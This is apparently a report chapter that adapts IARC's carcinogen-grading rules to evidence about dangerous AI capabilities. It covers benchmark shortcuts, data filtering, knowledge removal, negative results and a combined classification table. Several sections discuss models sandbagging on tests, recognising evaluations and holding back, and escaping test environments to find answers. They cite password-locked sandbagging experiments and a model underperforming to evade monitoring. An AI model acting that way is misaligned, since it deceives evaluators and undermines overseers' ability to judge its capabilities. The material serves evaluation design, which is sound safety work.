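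A characteristic is weaker evidence of a hazard when it is also common among things without that hazard. Suppose 20 out of 100 chemicals cause cancer, and 90% of the carcinogens and 60% of the other chemicals have a characteristic. Then 18 carcinogens and 48 other chemicals have it, so finding it in a chemical raises the chance that the chemical causes cancer from 20% to only 27%. If 60% of the carcinogens and 5% of the others had it, the chance would rise to 75%.

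IARC's rules address part of the criticism. IARC advises caution about oxidative stress unless an agent has other key characteristics, because non-carcinogens can also cause it. It also notes that large automated screening programmes were meant to select chemicals for further testing, not to identify the hazard of a particular chemical. Working Groups consider a much wider range of studies and look for consistent results across them.

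This is a good reply to Becker's analysis, but it doesn't show how common the characteristics are among harmless chemicals. To measure that, researchers would need many agents known not to cause cancer. In *Mechanistic Data Can Play a Pivotal Role in IARC Monographs Evaluations*, Benbrahim-Tallaa counted 119 agents in Group 1 and only one in the discontinued group for agents that probably don't cause cancer.

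An AI panel should ask how well any warning sign distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one. Almost every leading model can explain how to grow cells, so this ability hardly helps to make that distinction.

### When a success should not count

Some chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats by binding to a protein that then builds up in the kidney. People don't make this protein, so the tumours may not be evidence of a cancer risk in humans. IARC discounts animal tumours if there is strong evidence that the mechanism behind them doesn't operate in humans. Tumours elsewhere in the body may still count, and IARC typically doesn't apply the discount if there is also strong evidence that the agent has key characteristics of carcinogens.

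IARC applies the rule strictly. It has seven criteria for attributing kidney tumours to the rat protein. According to Benbrahim-Tallaa, pyridine, tetrahydrofuran and two other chemicals failed several of them, so IARC counted the tumours and put all four chemicals in Group 2B. An earlier decision seems to have reversed the burden of proof. The monkey virus SV40 causes cancer in laboratory animals, but IARC put it in Group 3 because there was no persuasive evidence that the rodent mechanism operates in people. The current rule is safer because it counts a worrying result until there is a good reason to dismiss it.

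The equivalent rule for AI would discount a test success if there is strong evidence that the model reached it by a method that would fail in practice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found an example in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its biology questions have four options each, so random guessing should score about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. That shortcut wouldn't help someone work out why a real experiment is failing, because there are no answer options to compare. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made a stricter version of the test, leaving out items that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question.

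Other shortcuts need more thought:

| How the model succeeded | Would this help an attacker? | What the panel should do |
|---|---|---|
| It picked the longest answer | No, because real problems don't come with options | Discount the success |
| It had memorised the answer | Yes, if the attacker needs that fact | Count it as evidence of knowledge, but not of solving new problems |
| It broke out of the test environment and found the answers | Not with the task in the test | Discount the score, but count the break-in as evidence of hacking ability |
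| It used a strange method that nobody had expected | Yes, if the method also works outside the test | Count the success |

A developer could abuse this rule by explaining away every alarming score, so the panel should require evidence that the model actually used the shortcut. It should also look at the model's score on questions where the shortcut doesn't help. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the panel's threshold is 50%. A check shows that 40 of the questions are easy to guess from the options, and the model got 36 of those right. It got 24 of the other 60 right, or 40%. That is below the threshold but well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably does know something about the subject.

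### Looking inside a model

An AI model consists largely of numbers that training adjusts automatically. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. They hope the field will make models safer, but aren't sure that current methods can deal with the most important failures that ordinary tests miss.

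One common method uses a probe, a simple classifier meant to detect information in the model's internal activity, such as whether the input text is about an airborne virus. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a practical survey of the field, warns that a highly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To show that it does, researchers have to change or remove the information and see whether the model's answers change.

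Another problem is that looking inside a model may reveal only what a few good questions would have revealed with less effort. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore compares each method with ordinary questioning under the same budget. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, questioning did at least as well as every internal method. Some internal methods helped when the explanations were missing or misleading.

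This suggests that interpretability is most useful when a panel can't trust a model's answers, for example because the model may be deliberately underperforming. But a developer that presents internal evidence should also show what the same effort spent questioning the model would have achieved. Otherwise, the panel can't tell whether the internal method added anything.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

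The clearest evidence of how a capability arises comes from training two models that differ only in their data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training because they contained terms related to dangerous biology. On a version of the biology test that scored each answer separately, the models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer.

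In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments, rather than whole documents, from training data. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they targeted medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold reduction in computing power.

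Leaving data out of a model's training can weaken a capability, but further training can restore it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn patterns in proteins. The largest model became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly changed on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored its performance for less than $80 of computing time. The researchers also estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100, although an attacker would need suitable data and some skill.

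A filtered model may not need retraining to answer questions about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer such questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtering is therefore much weaker evidence about what a model can answer with web search than about what it can answer by itself. A panel should also check how the developer filtered the data, because a model may learn a good deal from documents that the filter misses.

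### Taking hazardous knowledge out

IARC considers a mechanism better supported if suppressing it also suppresses tumours. The AI equivalent is to remove part of a model and see whether the capability disappears while everything else keeps working.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three publicly available models that contain many small networks, called experts, and use only some of them for any piece of text. They added experts to each model and used further training to concentrate hazardous knowledge in the new experts. When they removed those experts from a version of Qwen3.5, its score on the WMDP biology questions fell by 48.4 percentage points, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge changed by less than 3 points.

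Jin and colleagues then checked whether more training would restore the knowledge. They put the experts back, gave the complete model ordinary further training, and removed the experts again. The cut-down version's score on the biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. After the same training, a copy treated with the best competing method, which alters the model's existing parameters, went from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. That method had evidently suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it. A low score straight after removal is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has gone. Because the experts were in place during the training, the 42.8% result doesn't show how the cut-down version would respond if an outsider retrained it.

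Developers can also separate the knowledge during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on Wikipedia so that most of what it learned about biology went into particular parameters, and then set those parameters to zero. The model needed 92 million tokens (words or word fragments) of biology text to recover, compared with 13 million after a standard removal method. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built models with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The method worked on models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

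The separation is harder when subjects overlap. In a simpler experiment, Roland and colleagues removed a model's module for children's stories about deadlines. The model still did as well on those stories as an ordinary model that was 61% of the way through training, presumably because children's stories have a lot in common. Virology and ordinary biology also overlap, so a panel shouldn't expect to separate them completely.

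All three teams arranged for the knowledge to collect in a part they could remove. They showed that a capability can be confined to one part of a model, but not where it would be in a model trained in the usual way. Their results are most useful for classifying a version of a model from which the developer has removed something. The panel should then ask for tests of that version after serious attempts to retrain it, and classify it separately from the full model.

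### Inference from a related model

When there is strong evidence that an agent works in the same way as a class of agents that includes known or probable carcinogens, IARC generally puts it in Group 2A. Benbrahim-Tallaa gives the example of tetrachloroazobenzene, a contaminant of some herbicides, which IARC put in Group 2A without adequate evidence from people. A similar chemical structure can support the inference, but IARC also looks for similar biological activity.

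The AI equivalent of similar structure is the same design and number of parameters. The filtering experiments show that this isn't enough to infer similar capabilities, because models that matched on both differed greatly in what they knew about biology or viruses. A shared brand name is even weaker evidence. The inference is much stronger when one model is a lightly modified copy of another. If a developer adds refusal training to a model that can plan a cyberattack, the new version probably still has that capability.

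| Relationship to the classified model | Support for inferring the same capability |
|---|---|
| The same model with new safeguards or a little extra training | Strong |
| A larger model, trained on similar data by similar methods | Moderate, and stronger if their test results look alike |
| The same design and size, but unknown training data | Weak |
| The same company or product name | None |

Two closely related models can differ in a capability if the developer removed it from one of them, so a panel should ask what changed between them. The panel should also be more willing to infer that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because a little extra training can restore missing knowledge. How long such an inference holds for successor models depends on the rules for revising categories.

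### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Suppose that in a large, well-run trial, novices with AI succeeded twice as often as those without it, but nobody could explain why. Philosophers disagree about whether this would establish that AI caused the difference. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim requires evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism connects them. This is now called the Russo-Williamson thesis.

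A causal claim is stronger when it is supported by both a correlation and a known mechanism. Two things may occur together because something else causes them, and knowing that a mechanism links them makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. A mechanism alone can mislead, because another one may cancel it out. Exercise burns energy, for instance, but it also makes people hungry, so someone has to measure whether it leads to weight loss. Similarly, an AI model might give a novice useful instructions but also so much false confidence that the novice makes more mistakes.

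One objection comes from the history of medicine. In 1847, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had staff at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among mothers fell from over 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many doctors rejected his explanation, partly because it didn't fit their theories of disease, and germ theory came too late to help him. Defenders of the thesis can say that this describes how scientists came to accept the claim. Critics reply that the doctors should have accepted it sooner, and that people died because doctors demanded a mechanism.

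Another objection is that proposed mechanisms are often wrong. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats had a plausible mechanism, but they killed people. This doesn't refute Russo and Williamson, who never claimed that a mechanism was enough by itself. The philosopher Jeremy Howick's argument that good comparative studies can be enough to establish that a treatment works does challenge their view that a mechanism is necessary.

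The dispute also depends on what counts as evidence of a mechanism. The philosopher Phyllis Illari points out that the thesis needn't require two kinds of study, because a trial that rules out chance and bias is already some evidence that a mechanism exists, even if nobody knows the details. This reading makes the thesis easier to defend but less demanding, since almost any excellent trial might then satisfy it.

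IARC doesn't require separate mechanistic evidence when studies in people are sufficient, and that seems right for AI too. If several good trials show that a model helps novices produce a harmless virus, a panel shouldn't wait for a complete explanation of how it helps. But panels will usually also want to know whether the help would extend beyond the trial, to a dangerous virus or a newer model, and for that they need some idea of how the model helped. A model that helped by spotting contamination in photographs would probably help with other viruses that people grow in similar cells, but one that had only memorised one published recipe might not.

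### Grading mechanistic evidence

IARC calls mechanistic evidence strong when results from several different experimental systems are consistent and the evidence as a whole is coherent. A panel on AI could adapt its grades like this:

| Grade | What the panel needs to see |
|---|---|
| Strong | Several different methods point to the same explanation, and independent teams have confirmed the main results. At least one method uses the model in the claim or records of people using it. Changing or removing the suspected cause changes the capability as expected. For class inference, the model is a close relative of one with well-established capabilities, and nobody has shown that the capability is gone. |
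| Limited | The explanation is plausible, but an important gap remains. The evidence may come from only one method or from small research models, a probe may show that information is present but not that the model uses it, or a path to harm may depend mainly on expert opinion. |
| Inadequate | Nobody has investigated the mechanism, the studies are too flawed to interpret, or the results are negative. A plausible story without data also belongs here. |

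The panel should record which claim its grade applies to, because "strong evidence that the test score came from a shortcut" and "strong evidence that the model can guide a novice past a difficult step" would have opposite effects on the overall category.

By these definitions, the mechanistic evidence that current models can help novices produce a virus is limited. The Active Site conversations show which advice was useful and which was wrong, but researchers haven't yet shown that correcting the bad advice makes novices more successful. They could test this by giving one group a model's original answers and another group corrected versions, then comparing how many people in each group finish the task.

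## Judging negative results

Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or more attempts. The more thoroughly evaluators have tried these, the stronger the evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Developers depend heavily on negative results, because a model that lacks a dangerous capability doesn't need the safeguards for it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true before failed tests can support the conclusion that a model lacks such a capability. The testers must have considered every way the model could cause the harm and got the model's best performance. The test must also measure an ability the model would need to cause the harm. For instance, failing a test of deceptive emails doesn't rule out an attack that needs no emails.

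Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. They see no clear way to justify them when the AI acts by itself, because it might use methods that no human would think of. They want developers to publish their assumptions and outside experts to review the justifications. A panel should ask for the same, since a written list takes little effort and shows where a negative result is weakest.

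### Conditions for absence

IARC has a separate grade called "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity". For human evidence, the grade requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of exposures people encounter and consistently find no increase in cancer. The confidence intervals must be narrow, with an upper limit below or close to a relative risk of 1 (no effect). Because cancer can appear more than 20 years after exposure, studies with follow-up much shorter than about 30 years can't support the grade. Even then, the conclusion covers only the cancers, people and exposures studied, and IARC accepts that no study can exclude a very small risk.

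A study that was too small or too short to find an effect doesn't meet these conditions, so IARC would call its evidence "inadequate".

A panel on AI could add "evidence suggesting absence" to its grades for uplift trials and proxy evaluations:

| IARC's condition | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Several high-quality studies agree | At least two independent teams, using separately written tests, find no sign of the capability |
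| The studies cover every level of exposure that people encounter | The tests cover the tools, time and money that the actor in the claim could have |
| Cancer doesn't become more common as exposure rises | Performance has stopped rising as testers add attempts, tools or training |
| Confidence intervals are narrow and close to no effect | The intervals exclude the smallest effect that would satisfy the claim |
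| Follow-up lasts about 30 years | Trials and agent tasks run long enough for a slow success |
| The conclusion covers only the conditions studied | The verdict names the model version, its tools, the actor and the date |

The condition about rising performance is probably the most useful one for AI. If a model's score rises from 5% to 9% to 14% as testers give it more time, it is still below a 30% threshold, but 14% is unlikely to be its limit.

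### What the numbers rule out

Suppose a model fails a hacking task ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. The highest success rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/10) = 0.741

p = 0.259

At 95% confidence, ten straight failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 26%. Much lower rates could be dangerous. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs, but an attacker who could run it a hundred times would have a 99% chance of at least one success. To show that the success rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to the task they tested.

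Uplift trials have a similar problem when few people succeed. Hong and colleagues found that 6.6% of people without AI completed the core laboratory tasks. Suppose AI doubles that to 13.2%. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling.

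n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 317

The trial would need roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as Active Site had. With the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, it would need about 525 per group.

If both groups in the 320-person version had 21 successes, the confidence interval for the risk ratio would run from about 0.56 to 1.79. That excludes a doubling but is too wide to count as "close to no effect". Lowering the upper limit to 1.2 would take more than 3,000 people per group. Applying IARC's rule as written would make the absence of an effect almost impossible to show in a laboratory trial, so the table requires only that the interval exclude the smallest effect in the claim. Active Site's null result doesn't meet even that condition for a claim of doubling.

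### Weak elicitation

An AI model can fail a capability test because it detects that it is being tested and underperforms, or because the prompt didn't elicit the capability. Cancer researchers don't face either problem when they check whether mice develop tumours.

When a test misses a capability, the most common reason is probably weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompting, tools or further training, to bring out the best a model can do. In 2024, Google's Project Naptime repeated a set of hacking tests whose designers had made no such effort. Basic improvements in elicitation raised the score on one type of test from 5% to 100%, so using the original score to rule out that skill would have been a serious mistake.

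Götting notes in his article for SecureBio that a motivated user with time and resources can probably get more out of a model than a standard test does.

Refusals can also look like inability. To test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign without human help, Anthropic used a version that almost never refuses. That version fell well short of what the task required. The ordinary version refused, so testing it alone would not have shown whether the model was capable.

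### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

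The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider unprompted that they might be being tested or act on it. The real conversations it used came from public sources and may differ from a company's private traffic.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7, without being asked, mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one behavioural evaluation. The rate of recognition could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

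Recognising a test doesn't necessarily lower a model's score. Li and colleagues point out that a model could use the knowledge to cheat and so appear more capable than it is. But when a model fails a test it recognised, a panel can't assume that it would fail in the same way outside the test. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes that auditors report a restricted claim instead of a capability score. For example, a panel might write that a model failed a set of tasks under conditions that it could probably recognise as a test. This fits IARC's rule that a negative conclusion covers only the conditions studied.

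### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether experts could detect it. One team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly judging all three normal models to be sandbagging.

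The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved the normal models too, which made hidden ability hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly.

A panel needs to know what a model can do, and it can find that out without knowing why the model did badly on earlier tests. Testers can train the model and use the higher score, which is close to what Taylor and colleagues recommend for now.

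Underperformance tied to a password may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model has chosen through its own reasoning. The tests also had clear correct answers, and training on answers from other tests didn't work. Training on correct answers is hardest to use where the potential harm is worst, because testers assessing a claim about designing new pathogens, for example, would have no safe correct answer to train on.

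It is much less clear how often models sandbag without being trained or told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for particular scores on a general knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible. According to the technology site Sify, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes underperform on purpose without being caught, but the researchers had instructed it to evade monitoring.

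To look for sandbagging or refusals in Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous capability tests, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. The company thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. The thezvi newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6* objects that this could stop being true just when the danger becomes serious. Finding no sandbagging in the sample is reassuring about careless sandbagging but is weak evidence about a model that hides it well.

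### Evidence of a thorough search

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft template for developers' policies, describes a good standard for ruling out a capability. Testers choose tasks that any model with the capability could almost certainly do, then show that the model under test can't do them even after the kind of effort someone with a stolen copy might make. That effort could include training the model on harmful tasks, connecting it to whatever tools help most, and having several copies work together. An outside organisation reviews the result.

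A long list of techniques doesn't prove that they worked, so a panel should also ask a second team to test the model independently with the same access. If the first team scores 20% and the second scores 45%, the first result mostly reflected the first team's ability, and the model's limit may be even higher than 45%. If both teams score near 20% using different methods, 20% is a much more believable estimate of the model's limit.

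The panel could also check whether a testing team can find abilities known to be present. When IARC judges laboratory studies, it considers whether they included positive controls, which are samples that should give a positive result if the method works. For AI, the control would be a model with a deliberately hidden ability, like the ones Taylor and colleagues built. If a team can't find the hidden ability in that model, its negative results on other models shouldn't be used to rule abilities out.

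To check for test awareness, developers can change the model's internal activity associated with it and run the test again. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed models' safety-related behaviour. If the score rises, the original negative result was unreliable. An unchanged score is somewhat reassuring, provided the intervention made the model less aware of the test.

The tests must also be hard enough for the model to fail. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" a higher level of autonomy, because Opus 4.6 had saturated them.

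Developers can sometimes avoid a full search by comparing a new model with one they have already tested. METR's template allows this, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A verdict reached this way can't be stronger than the earlier one it relies on, because testers who overlooked a capability in the first model will probably overlook it in the second.

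### The costs of being wrong

Götting argues that for biological weapons, wrongly ruling out a capability is far worse than wrongly ruling it in. The first mistake could contribute to mass deaths, so a panel should demand stronger evidence to rule a capability out than to rule it in. IARC's rules for animal studies have a similar imbalance. Tumours in both sexes of one species can be sufficient evidence that an agent causes cancer, but evidence that it doesn't requires studies in both sexes of at least two species.

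One objection to a strict standard for negative results is that a developer could never get past "cannot rule out". No number of failures proves that the next attempt will fail, and researchers can always think of another prompt to try. IARC's old group for probable non-carcinogens contained only one agent, which supports this worry. False alarms also do harm. Vaccine researchers may lose access to a useful tool, and if every model carries the same warning, people will start to ignore it. A developer that can never clear a model also has little reason to pay for good tests.

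This is a strong argument against demanding certainty, but a standard can be high without being impossible to meet. METR's template calls for reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, with a safety margin. A developer that can't provide this evidence must add safeguards or halt work until they are in place. The panel needs to decide in advance how much evidence is enough, which it can work out from the consequences of its two possible mistakes.

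### A stopping rule

Let M be the cost of clearing a model that has the capability, and F the cost of keeping safeguards on a model that lacks it. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, given the evidence so far. If the safeguards work, the expected cost of clearing the model is pM, and the expected cost of keeping the safeguards is (1 − p)F. Clearing the model is the better choice when

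pM < (1 − p)F, or equivalently p < F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the panel should clear the model only when p is below 1%.

Suppose the panel starts with a 20% probability that the model has the capability. Each round of testing has a 50% chance of finding the capability if the model has it, and never finds it if the model doesn't. Each round that finds nothing halves the odds that the model has it. These numbers are invented, and a real panel should publish its own so that others can substitute theirs.

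| Clean rounds | Probability that the model has the capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

The panel can clear the model after five clean rounds. If any round finds the capability, testing stops and the panel concludes that the model has it. For a milder harm, where a miss is only nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10% and two clean rounds are enough. The severity of each error should affect only the decision about safeguards, not the grade of the evidence.

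The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, which is optimistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every round would miss the capability if the model had it, perhaps because the model recognises all the tests and holds back. The probability that the model has the capability can then never fall below 2.4%, however many clean rounds there are, and the critics are right that more of the same testing will never clear the model. The panel should stop testing this way, keep the safeguards, and explain what evidence would change its mind.

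To get below 1%, testers would have to reduce the chance of a shared blind spot from 10% to less than about 4%. They might do this by training the model on the test tasks, or by showing that their methods reliably find planted abilities. If they reduced it to 2%, six clean rounds would be enough.

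## Combining the evidence into one category

Written rules for combining grades into one evidence category make it less likely that the same grades will lead to different categories. Suppose a panel has graded the evidence from trials as limited, the proxy evaluations as sufficient and the mechanistic evidence as inadequate. If it combines these grades by discussion alone, it might choose "probable" in March and "possible" in June because different people were in the room or because a developer complained.

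### The rules for carcinogens

IARC sets out its rules in a table. Sufficient evidence from people puts an agent in Group 1, regardless of the other streams of evidence. An agent can also reach Group 1 through sufficient evidence from animals combined with strong mechanistic evidence in people exposed to it. For example, laboratory animals might develop tumours after breathing a gas, while factory workers who breathe it show the kind of genetic damage that leads to cancer.

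Group 2A generally requires two of three findings: limited evidence from people, sufficient evidence from animals, and strong mechanistic evidence. At least one of the two has to involve exposed people or human cells or tissues. If both came only from rats, for example, a difference between rats and people could make both misleading. A chemical that causes tumours in rats through a mechanism seen only in rats therefore goes into Group 2B, which generally requires one finding. Most other agents go into Group 3.

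Since 1971, IARC has put 135 agents in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A and 329 in Group 2B, according to *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer*. Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", is larger than the other two combined, and a panel on AI should likewise expect to classify many capabilities as "possible" hazards.

A Working Group may "exceptionally" choose a different category from the table's if it gives a clear rationale. It may also publish competing interpretations of the evidence and indicate how much support each had. Allowing exceptions is sensible because nobody can foresee every combination of evidence, but a panel could use them to ignore the table whenever the result was awkward. A panel on AI should publish a count of its departures from the table, and rewrite the table if it departs in one case out of three.

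### A table for AI capabilities

The table below is an original proposal, adapted from IARC's. No AI developer or public body appears to have published one like it for AI capabilities. The table covers claims about people using AI, and its category names have no numerical meaning. "Strong" in the mechanistic column means strong evidence for the capability, unless otherwise noted.

| Human uplift trials | Proxy evaluations | Mechanistic analysis | Category | Why |
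|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | Established | People did what the claim describes, and did it more often with AI. |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, including records of people using the model | Established | The tests show the skill, and the records show that people can make use of it. |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything else | Probable | Trials and tests usually go wrong for different reasons, so one mistake is unlikely to explain both. |
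| Limited | Limited or inadequate | Strong | Probable | A known mechanism makes it less likely that the trial result was luck. |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, but without records of people using the model | Probable | Experiments on the model show that its scores aren't a quirk of the tests. |
| Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong, because a close relative of the model is already established or probable | Probable | Small changes to a model rarely remove a capability. |
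| Limited | Limited or inadequate | Limited or inadequate | Possible | One believable trial deserves a warning, but chance or bias could explain it. |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Possible | Similar scores have gone with real success before, but this model may be different. |
| Inadequate | Limited or inadequate | Strong | Possible | A mechanism can be real and still too weak to matter. |
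| Inadequate | Limited | Limited | Possible | The top grade for proxies is hard to reach, so two limited grades can represent a good deal of evidence. |
| Evidence suggesting absence | Evidence suggesting absence | Limited or inadequate | Probably absent | Neither the model nor people using it succeeded, despite a thorough search. |
| Inadequate | Evidence suggesting absence | Strong evidence that the capability is missing | Probably absent | Few teams could afford a laboratory trial large enough to show absence. |
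| Any other combination | | | Not classifiable | The evidence is too thin or too contradictory. |

Before reading the table, the panel should set aside any test success it has discounted because the model used a shortcut that would fail in practice.

The table differs from IARC's in two ways. Under IARC's rules, an agent with limited evidence from animals, limited mechanistic evidence and no useful evidence from humans goes into Group 3. The AI table classifies the equivalent case as "possible", because its top grade for proxies requires a link to real outcomes that IARC doesn't require of animal studies. The AI table also has a "probably absent" category, although IARC abolished its own. It has this category because a developer has to decide within weeks whether a new model needs safeguards, whereas IARC can leave a chemical in Group 3 for decades.

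### Trials with people but no laboratory

Some uplift trials have human participants but measure only what they do at a computer. IARC has a similar problem with studies of people that measure something other than cancer. It decides how to use these studies by looking at how the outcome relates to cancer. Some benign tumours turn into cancers, so studies of benign tumours can strengthen the evidence from studies of cancer. IARC reviews studies of early biological signs of an agent's effects as part of the mechanistic evidence, even though the participants are people.

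A panel on AI can draw the line between human trials and proxy evaluations in much the same place. If participants completed a real step towards the outcome, such as writing the plan they would follow, the trial stays with the human trials but can't be graded above "limited". If they answered test questions, it belongs with the proxy evaluations. If the claimed outcome happens on a computer, as a cyberattack does, a trial at a computer is a full uplift trial.

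For the claim that AI helps novices produce a virus, the study of virus-recovery plans that CSIS cites would count as a human trial. Most of Zhang and colleagues' study would count as a proxy evaluation, because six of its eight sets of problems are multiple-choice or short-answer questions. The other two sets involve longer work, such as designing pieces of DNA, and the panel could judge them separately.

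When participants can simply copy the model's answers, a controlled comparison of people with and without AI mostly measures the model's own score. It therefore belongs with exams, even though it is a controlled trial. A panel that grouped it with the laboratory trials would hide the gap between the two kinds of outcome.

### AI systems that act alone

An uplift trial can't test a claim about an AI system acting without a human user, because there is nobody for it to help. Proxy evaluations then become the top stream, and the table gets shorter:

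| Proxy evaluations | Mechanistic analysis | Category | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Established | The system has done almost exactly what the claim describes. |
| Limited | Strong | Probable | The mechanism suggests that the success wasn't peculiar to one test. |
| Limited | Limited or inadequate | Possible | The system did something relevant, but a flaw in the test could explain it. |
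| Inadequate | Strong | Possible | The system seems to have the ability, but nobody has seen it do the task. |
| Any other combination | | Not classifiable | There is too little evidence to go on. |

A well-documented real incident should count as sufficient evidence if it matches the claim. IARC normally considers reports of individual cases too weak to establish a cause, but it makes rare exceptions, as it did for plants containing aristolochic acid. The break-in at Hugging Face is the AI equivalent. It showed that those models could get into a real company's systems, so a test on a simulated network isn't needed to establish that.

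This table has no row for "probably absent". Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about failed tests apply most strongly to systems that act alone, so a panel can confirm a capability in such a system far more easily than it can rule one out. The panel should rate the capability "probably absent" only when the system fails even easy tasks that anything with the capability could do.

### Where the comparison with cancer fails

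Researchers can combine a new study of benzene with fifty years of older ones because the substance doesn't change. But AI developers replace their models so quickly that the three columns of the table may describe different models. For instance, the columns might contain a trial from 2025, a benchmark score from 2026 and an experiment on a smaller model.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe a related difficulty in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Engineers can assess a power grid by listing its generators, lines and transformers and combining their known failure rates. Modern AI models can't be divided into components like that, and further training or a new release can change how they make decisions.

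The more serious problem is that models may behave differently during tests. Agreement between streams counts as a good sign in the table because different kinds of study usually have different flaws. For example, poor care of laboratory mice doesn't affect the death records of factory workers. But a model that holds back whenever it recognises a test could do this in a benchmark, an uplift trial and an experiment on its internal activity, and all three streams would then support the same wrong conclusion.

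*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that extra sources can't solve this. If the model follows a single strategy once it suspects a test, the combined results can reveal no more about its true abilities than that strategy allows. This mainly undermines negative results, since a model can't complete a difficult task by holding back. A panel can therefore trust the upper rows of the table more than the "probably absent" rows.

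### GRADE

Medical researchers often rate evidence with a system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. As *Effectiveness of Psychological Treatments for Problematic Use of Internet, Video Games* describes the procedure, randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. Reviewers then subtract one or two levels for each serious problem of five kinds:

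- bias in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree
- evidence that doesn't quite match the question
- imprecise estimates
- signs that unwelcome results went unpublished

Studies without random assignment can occasionally move up, for example if the effect is very large.

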